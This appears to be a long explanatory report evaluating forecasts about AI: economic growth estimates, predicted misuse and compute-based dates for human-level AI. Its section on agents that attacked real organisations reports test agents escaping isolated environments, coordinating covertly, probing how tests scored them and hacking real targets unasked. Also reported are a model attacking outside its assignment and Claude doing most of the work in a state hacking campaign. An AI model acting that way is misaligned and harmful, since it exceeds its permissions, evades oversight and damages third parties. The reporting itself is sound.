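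PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* warns, under the heading "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction", that the gains from AI may not show up in growth figures because wars, trade disputes or financial crises could cancel them out.

Goldman's estimate changed in a similar way when others repeated it. Even the bank's own summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, kept the word "could", but the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer gave the estimate as "an increase of 7% in world GDP" over "the next 10 years". Goldman's economists had meant a decade that might not begin until the 2030s or later, whereas a reader of the magazine would naturally start counting in 2023.

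### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises total factor productivity by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%.

His main estimate multiplies four numbers:

- 19.9% is the share of the economy's tasks that are exposed to AI, weighted by their value.
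- 23% is the share of those tasks that companies could profitably automate within ten years.
- 27% is the saving in labour costs on each automated task.
- 53.5% is roughly labour's share of the cost of those tasks.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The first draft gave 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, stressed that this was the ten-year total, and its writer would have found 0.71 percentage points plausible as a change in productivity growth. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to 0.53%, because most of the experiments behind the 27% had tested easy tasks. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual cough, a good decision depends on context, and there is often no simple measure of success for a machine to learn from.

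Output would rise by more than productivity because companies would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the rise in output as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table uses Acemoglu's formula with different numbers. The 25% is the share of tasks that Hatzius and colleagues thought AI could automate. The 80% is Anthropic's November 2025 estimate of how much time Claude saved on the tasks in 100,000 conversations.

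| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 25% of tasks are exposed, instead of 19.9% | 0.83% |
| Companies can profitably automate all the exposed tasks, instead of 23% | 2.9% |
| Labour costs fall by 80%, instead of 27% | 2.0% |
| All three | 10.7% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree on how many tasks AI could affect. They disagree about how many of those tasks companies will automate and how much each one will save, and because the formula multiplies the inputs, being optimistic about both produces a very large number. (The theorem works best for small changes, so the last row is rough.)

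The 23% figure is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a company often had to pay for a system built for one job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A language model can do many jobs without being rebuilt, and prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. But companies may also have to reorganise their work and check the results, and those costs don't fall as fast.

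The 27% is an average from two experiments with early language models, one on writing tasks and the other on customer support. Better models should save more time, but Anthropic's 80% is probably too high, because Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and people may spend a lot of time checking and correcting its work outside the conversation. Anthropic calculated that Claude's time savings could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if everyone adopted current models over ten years. In January 2026 it cut this estimate to about one point after allowing for tasks on which Claude fails.

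In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's framework. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times his figure. The framework therefore doesn't necessarily produce a pessimistic forecast.

### New tasks and faster science

A more basic objection is that Acemoglu counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with his own list of ways AI could raise productivity. The list also includes creating new tasks and improving work that machines already do, but his main estimate leaves both out. It also leaves out faster science. If AI helped researchers find better drugs, materials or computer chips, each discovery could lead to others and growth itself might speed up, an effect that adding up savings on today's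 tasks would miss.

The objection has some historical support. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by the economist David Autor and others, who found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. An estimate based only on the time early computers saved would have left out new occupations such as web design.

Acemoglu allows that new tasks could matter, but when he asked where they would come from, he answered, "I don't think we know those yet". He also thinks scientific breakthroughs are unlikely to affect the economy much within ten years, and points out that some new tasks, such as designing more manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

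His answer on timing is fairly strong for medicine, where trials alone can take many years, and the new occupations Autor describes took eight decades to appear. It is weaker for software, because a company can release an improvement to millions of users in a day. If AI substantially speeds up AI research, the models of 2030 could also be far better than those used in the experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% figure.

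### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Most of the newer forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and Goldman's. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. That is close to the top of Acemoglu's range.

In 2025, PwC published a successor to its 2017 forecast, this time removing AI from the baseline before adding its effects back. PwC's *Value in motion* describes how the firm wrote several scenarios and converted each into numbers for its model. The most favourable result is in the headline of Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*. In the least favourable scenario, where people don't trust AI and companies use it badly, the gain is only about one percentage point. The highest figure is almost the same as in 2017, but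 the forecast date is five years later.

Even forecasts that assume very capable AI often show only moderate growth. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, economists considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast of annual American growth for that scenario was below 5%. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), AI automates research as well as ordinary work, and growth keeps accelerating for 75 years, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been.

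They attribute this to what they call weak links. The slowest tasks come to limit the whole project, so speeding up the others hardly helps. Suppose that designing a bridge takes a year and building it takes three. If AI cuts the design work to a day, the bridge still takes three years. Economists who expect explosive growth can reply that robots will eventually do the building too. The disagreement is then about how soon machines can do nearly everything, rather than how well they do some things.

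### Productivity, adoption and profits so far

American labour productivity grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, up from the 1.5% that Hatzius and colleagues gave as the recent average. This could be an early effect of AI, but companies were also recovering from the disruption of the pandemic, and productivity has grown much more slowly in Britain and the euro area, where workers can use the same chatbots. The gain of less than 0.07% a year that Acemoglu forecast would be too small to detect, since statisticians often revise annual productivity growth by several times that amount.

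In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is several times Acemoglu's rate and a third of Goldman's. Their forecast could be wrong, and managers who have just paid for a new technology have a reason to expect good results.

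In the McKinsey Global Institute's simulation, about 70% of companies adopted at least one kind of AI by 2030. This forecast seems to have come true early by McKinsey's own count, but not by the US Census Bureau's. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau, whose figures include millions of small businesses, found that only about 18% of businesses used AI at the end of 2025.

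Profits have lagged behind adoption. In the same McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents reported any effect from AI on their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. AI can be useful without raising profits, because competition can lead companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. But combined with the executives' answers on productivity, the small effect on profits suggests that most companies hadn't yet gained much.

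### Why investment isn't the promised gain

Spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* was far too low. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and their equipment.

This spending counts towards GDP when it happens. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips. The other $400 million counts towards domestic output that year, even if nobody ever uses the data centre. The gain that PwC and Goldman forecast would come later, if other businesses used the computing power to produce more with the same amount of work.

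Imports explain much of the disagreement about how much AI has lifted growth. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He didn't subtract imports, and he warned that other parts of the economy might have grown faster without the AI boom. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, allowed for imports and concluded in early 2026 that AI investment had added basically nothing to American growth in 2025. Neither calculation measures whether AI has made workers more productive.

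### Can anyone check what AI added?

World output grew by about 2.7% a year from 2017 to 2025 at market exchange rates, slower than PwC expected without any new AI. To reach PwC's figure of almost $130 trillion by 2030, the world economy would have to grow by more than 6% a year from 2026.

PwC could still claim to have been right, because its estimate is the difference between output with new AI and output without it, and nobody can observe the second. If output in 2030 is $110 trillion in 2016 prices, PwC could argue that the pandemic and trade disputes would have held it to $96 trillion without AI, while a sceptic could argue that it would still have reached $109 trillion.

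PwC built its 2017 baseline from past trends in technology, which already included some AI, and it acknowledges that it can't say exactly how much of the gain would be additional. GDP also misses some of AI's benefits. If a free chatbot helps a tenant write a letter that gets her deposit back, she is better off but measured output hardly changes.

Economists can compare companies or workers who adopt AI with similar ones who don't. These comparisons are good evidence about those companies and workers, but economists can't simply add up the results to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy, because a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from a competitor that hasn't.

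## Forecasts of misuse and of systems acting without authorisation

Predictions of harm are often easier to check than predictions of growth, because an attack or an accident usually has a date and a victim. Two early publications, from 2015 and 2018, warned that people would use AI as a weapon. Much of what they described has since happened, although often late or on a small scale. In 2026 it also emerged that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without being asked to.

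### Autonomous weapons "within years, not decades"

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. One example in the letter is an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a set description. The definition excludes drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people as signatories by January 2016.

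The usual test case is a battle near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces allied to Libya's UN-backed government pursued the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes UN investigators on the battle. They reported that weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

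It is unclear whether the drones killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the investigators described a possible use and never said for certain that people had died, while Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says they implied that some probably had. But the signatories predicted only that the weapons would be feasible. They were right, though the prediction was arguably too safe, since Israel's Harpy, which finds enemy radars and dives into them without further instructions, dates from the 1990s.

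Their predictions about what would follow are harder to judge, and remain open because none had a deadline. They expected a global arms race if any major power pushed ahead, and thought autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials. They also expected terrorists and dictators to get them eventually. Russia and Ukraine now make attack drones by the million, but a human pilot still chooses the target for most of them. There is no well-documented terrorist attack with an autonomous weapon. There is no ban on autonomous weapons, and governments were still discussing the subject in Geneva in September 2026.

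### The misuse report of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered a much wider range of dangers. Its 26 authors, from universities, companies and campaign groups, drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They considered only deliberate harm using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and the risk of a careless race between AI developers.

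Their central argument was that AI would lower the cost of attacks. A fraudster can send the same crude email to a million people, or spend days researching one victim and writing to her in the style of a colleague. The second approach works much better, but it takes too much skilled labour to use on everyone. If software can do the research and the writing, the fraudster can send convincing, personalised emails to many people. More people can then afford to carry out such attacks, and victims who were once too poor or obscure to be worth the effort become targets.

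Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack at the time, but they cited demonstrations by security researchers. In one, a system tailored tweets to each recipient's interests and got many people to click on a link. They also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast was probably too early, but it is hard to check because victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the message that fooled them.

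They listed 19 scenarios but warned that these weren't "definitive forecasts", since some might prove impossible within five years and others might be possible but not be attempted. The deadline is also a little vague, because *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, quotes one author on the next five to ten years. The five-year deadline passed in February 2023 and the ten-year deadline falls in February 2028.

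The table gives verdicts as of late 2026. It includes attacks by armies and governments because Brundage and colleagues' definition of malicious use covers them.

| Scenario from 2018 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | |
| Messages and false identities tailored to each victim | Happened | In 2024 fraudsters who posed as colleagues on a video call took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup |
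| Automated discovery of software flaws | Happened | In 2025 spies had Anthropic's Claude look for flaws in their targets' systems |
| More sophisticated automated hacking | Happened | The same spies left most of the work to Claude |
| Crowds of bots overwhelm a website by imitating human visitors | Not seen | Such bots exist, but no well-known attack depended on AI |
| Criminals automate routine work, such as dealing with ransom victims | Smaller scale | In 2025 Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations |
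| Software selects victims by their wealth and willingness to pay | Smaller scale | The same criminal had Claude work out how much to demand |
| Attackers corrupt the data from which AI learns | Smaller scale | Most examples are researchers' experiments, though some pro-Russian websites seem to aim their articles at chatbots |
| Outsiders reconstruct a private model by questioning it | Smaller scale | Researchers recovered part of two OpenAI models in 2024 |
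| **Physical** | | |
| Terrorists repurpose commercial AI systems | Not seen | Armed groups attack with commercial drones, but people steer them |
| Unskilled attackers gain the abilities of skilled ones | Happened, in war | Software helps Ukrainian drone pilots to hit moving targets |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Smaller scale | Ukrainian crews have launched groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks |
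| Swarms of robots watch large areas and attack together | Smaller scale | Those groups usually contain only a handful of drones |
| Attacks continue without a link to the attacker | Happened, in war | Some drones in Ukraine complete an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's signal |
| **Political** | | |
| States use automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Happened | Police in Moscow have used facial recognition to detain protesters |
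| Realistic fake recordings of leaders | Happened | A fake video of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender appeared in March 2022. It was crude, but later fakes are much better |
| Disinformation tailored to individual voters in swing districts | Not seen | Campaigns write messages with AI, but there is no well-documented case of this at scale |
| Software finds influential people for propagandists to approach | Smaller scale | Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, compiled profiles of American politicians |
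| Bots drown accurate information in noise | Smaller scale | NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has found more than a thousand sites filled with AI-written articles |
| Manipulators exploit the systems that choose what users see | Smaller scale | Romania's top court annulled an election in 2024 after intelligence services described such a campaign on TikTok. AI's part in it is unclear |

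By this count, seven scenarios happened, nine happened on a smaller scale and three haven't been seen. Of the seven, only state surveillance and fake recordings had clearly happened by February 2023, when the five years ended. Those were among the easier predictions, since some governments were already using automated surveillance in 2018. Most of the digital attacks needed language models that could write convincingly and use other software, and ChatGPT came out only three months before the deadline. If the predictions were meant to cover ten years, their timing was much better.

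Brundage and colleagues missed one of the most common abuses. Deeptrace, a company that tracked fake videos, found 14,678 of them online in 2019 and classed 96% as pornography made without the subject's consent. The 2018 scenarios include fake videos of state leaders, but none of ordinary women or schoolgirls. The researchers focused mostly on threats to institutions, and they acknowledged their list was incomplete.

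### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Brundage and colleagues also urged researchers to reconsider how openly they published. OpenAI, which employed three of the 26 authors, did so with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

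OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 in May, the third in August and the largest in November, by which time it had found "minimal evidence of misuse". Its staff had watched public websites and forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues found no sign that they had written any code for spam or phishing. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning may therefore have given a few people the idea of misusing the model.

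This monitoring was very unlikely to detect misuse by a competent government agency, as Solaiman and colleagues admit. Still, the feared flood of fake text didn't appear in 2019 or in the months after OpenAI released the full model.

GPT-2's limited ability is a better explanation for the lack of harm than OpenAI's caution. Getting convincing messages out of the model consistently took a lot of human supervision, so propagandists may have saved little effort by using it. OpenAI could argue that delaying the release prevented the harm, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. But if the delay had been holding back abuse, the abuse should have surged once anyone could download the model. Students at Brown University had also published a similar model before the nine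 months were over.

Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, came to a similar view. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, describes himself and his colleagues as "wild-eyed technologists" who made "some very confident claims". Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with investors, who may be right about what will happen but are unlikely to be right about when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20. The uses OpenAI feared became common after 2022, with far better models.

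A mistaken alarm can make the next one less credible, but OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months. Staged release also has practical limits. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator in 2022 through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

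More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected realistic fake recordings, or deepfakes, to mislead voters on a huge scale. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake version of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

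People who counted cases afterwards found far fewer than the warnings had suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

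Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Half involved no attempt to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters because reporters who showed their faces risked arrest. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan thought the makers could usually have produced something similar quite cheaply without AI. A propagandist can slow down a real video until the speaker sounds drunk, or put a false caption on an old photograph.

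These counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised and most of those that circulated in private messages. They also can't show how many votes a fake changed. In a close election one recording might change the result, so a few fakes could still have a large effect. But the warnings were mostly about the number of fakes, and they were wrong about that in 2024.

The argument that warnings prevented the harm is stronger here than for GPT-2. American regulators ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Some of those users must have given up, but others could turn to free image generators without such restrictions, and these didn't produce a flood of fakes either. Precautions probably reduced the number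 of fakes, but the low demand that Kapoor and Narayanan describe seems to explain more of the result.

### Espionage, cyber tests and a laboratory trial

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to hack into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

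The campaign resembles what Brundage and colleagues described, in that software did skilled work that had limited how many targets a team could attack. But it was less efficient than Anthropic's 90% estimate suggests. Some passwords that Claude's output listed as obtained didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to verify because Anthropic published few technical details.

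Government tests show the same trend. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In September 2026 The Next Web described the institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

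The evidence on biology is much less alarming, at least for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled work with viruses. Only 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five), a difference too small to be meaningful.

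The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The result counts against the claim that chatbots had already turned beginners into capable virologists by mid-2025. It doesn't settle what later models can do, or how much they help people with training.

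### Agents that attacked real organisations

Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out unintended harm. In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents caused this kind of harm when they broke out of a test and attacked what NDTV calls "another AI firm", Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment.

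METR, which tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

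Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations since April during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. One model also published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents support part of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, since the agents did harm by pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given these agents hacking tasks, and mistakes in the test environments gave the agents access to real targets. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about how agents behave when given ordinary tasks, such as booking flights. The known damage was also far smaller than the catastrophes that experts had been asked to consider the previous autumn.

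### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 people from 37 countries how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause serious harm by late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The first round was in September 2025. In October and again in November, participants saw the spread of answers and the reasons given for them, and could revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

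For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 15 points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations would take no additional precautions against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which they would take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

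Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
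| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers that and more, including harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal or fails in some other way, so one disaster could belong in both rows. The experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with the precautions in place. The second scenario doesn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

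NDTV summarised all this as "a 10 per cent chance" that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. The experts gave at least that chance to each of 18 risks separately. If these were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and one disaster could lead to another. They didn't ask for a combined figure, but the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so based on these answers it should be at least 21.5%.

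The answers may not be reliable. Saeri and colleagues point out that the participants were specialists in AI risk without proven records as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers. Each participant also rated only the subjects they knew, which may be the ones that worry them most. The published figures are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only variation within the panel, not any error that its members share.

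### Would anyone recognise the catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A single scale lets them compare very different risks, but these thresholds aren't equally high. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, whereas American regulators typically use more than $10 million. A forecaster who expects an expensive software failure and one who expects an engineered plague could both assign 20 points to "catastrophic".

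Hardly anyone would call some financial losses above $100 billion catastrophes. On 27 January 2025 the market value of the chip company Nvidia fell by almost $600 billion, mainly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an impressive and apparently cheap model. If the same thing happened in 2028, judges could disagree about whether it was a financial catastrophe caused by competition between AI developers or an ordinary stock market loss.

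The scale also has a gap between its top two levels. "Severe" ends at $10 billion, but a loss of $50 billion is still too small to count as "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues had planned to start "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised the threshold after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Anyone judging the forecasts would also have to decide whether to add up five years of small frauds or require one enormous event, and how much of the loss AI had caused. Saeri and colleagues didn't name a source of data or anyone to settle disputes.

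A pandemic that killed two million people and was started with AI's help would clearly count, if investigators could establish AI's role. For power centralisation or false information, reasonable judges could disagree in late 2030 about whether events counted. As with forecasts of extinction, a first year without such a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the forecasts are right, since even a 21.5% chance over five years, spread evenly, is less than 5% a year.

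## Dates derived from computing power and measured trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for human-level AI instead of asking experts for one. They take a quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate, such as the computation a developer can afford, and work out when it will reach the amount that human-level AI would need. If a developer can afford C operations and needs N, and the affordable amount grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

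log(N / C) / log(g)

If the AI being forecast needs a thousand times more computing power than is affordable today, and the affordable amount doubles every year, the wait is about ten years. But nobody knows how much computing power it needs, and the growth rate may change.

### Kurzweil's date of 2029 and his bet

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google, has used this method since the 1990s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he estimated that imitating the brain would take about 10^16 calculations a second, that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by around 2020, and that good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which.

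Hardware prices have fallen more slowly than he expected. In 2020 a graphics card costing a little under $1,000 performed roughly 10^14 low-precision operations a second, about a hundredth of his figure. His date could still be right, because developers now train a model on tens of thousands of chips.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake, $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that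 of two of the three people.

This test is much harder than the ones chatbots have passed so far, because a suspicious judge with two hours has many more chances to catch a contradiction. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil was unimpressed and published his own conversation with it. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

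As far as is publicly known, the bet was still open in late 2026. Anyone who wants a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it, so the lack of an official pass is weak evidence about whether today's models could pass. Barnett (2020) posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. But a machine could win the bet for him by conversing well and still be unable to do most jobs.

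The South Korean newspaper article *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that Kurzweil repeated in April that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest. He accepted that AI might cause unemployment but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. In 2016 he predicted that from about 2029 medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but he now gives 2032 as the date.

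### Cotra's six biological anchors

The most influential calculation of this kind is a draft report from 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, calls it the most informative forecast its author knows. (The author, Holden Karnofsky, helped to run the foundation.)

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that, running as many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She counted computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

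The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. It wasn't obvious what to count, so she considered six "anchors". *Grokking Bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes them and how much weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What training would require | Median estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
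|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Learning tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
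| Neural network, long horizon | Learning tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the short and long horizons a combined 35%, but published summaries disagree about which got more. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, while a model learning to run a company might get none for months. For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimated the computation needed for training by multiplying the computation per second of experience by the length of the horizon and the number of examples needed, so models with longer horizons take much more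 computation to train.

She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Its unadjusted figure also implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, was already enough for a transformative model. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm.

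### From required operations to a year

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

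Here is a simplified version for the medium horizon, starting with a developer who spends $1 billion at the beginning of 2025:

- Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. After two halvings of the price it buys 4 × 10^17, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
- Algorithms have also doubled in efficiency twice, so this is worth 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2020.
- The model needs 3 × 10^34, about 19 million times as much, which is 24.2 doublings.
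- Spending adds half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3.

24.2 / 1.3 = 18.6 years, so the developer can afford the model in 2043. (The limit on spending would apply from the early 2040s and delay this slightly.)

| Change to the example | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| The model needs ten times as much computation | 2046 |
| A dollar buys ten times as much computation from the start | 2041 |
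| From 2025, algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2034 |

A tenfold error in a starting value moves the date by only two and a half years, because a tenfold change is 3.3 doublings. An error in a growth rate has a much bigger effect because it compounds every year.

Cotra's full model used a range of values for each anchor and combined the anchors by weight. It gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. This is later than the date in the example because more than a third of the weight was on computing requirements much larger than the medium horizon's.

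### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040
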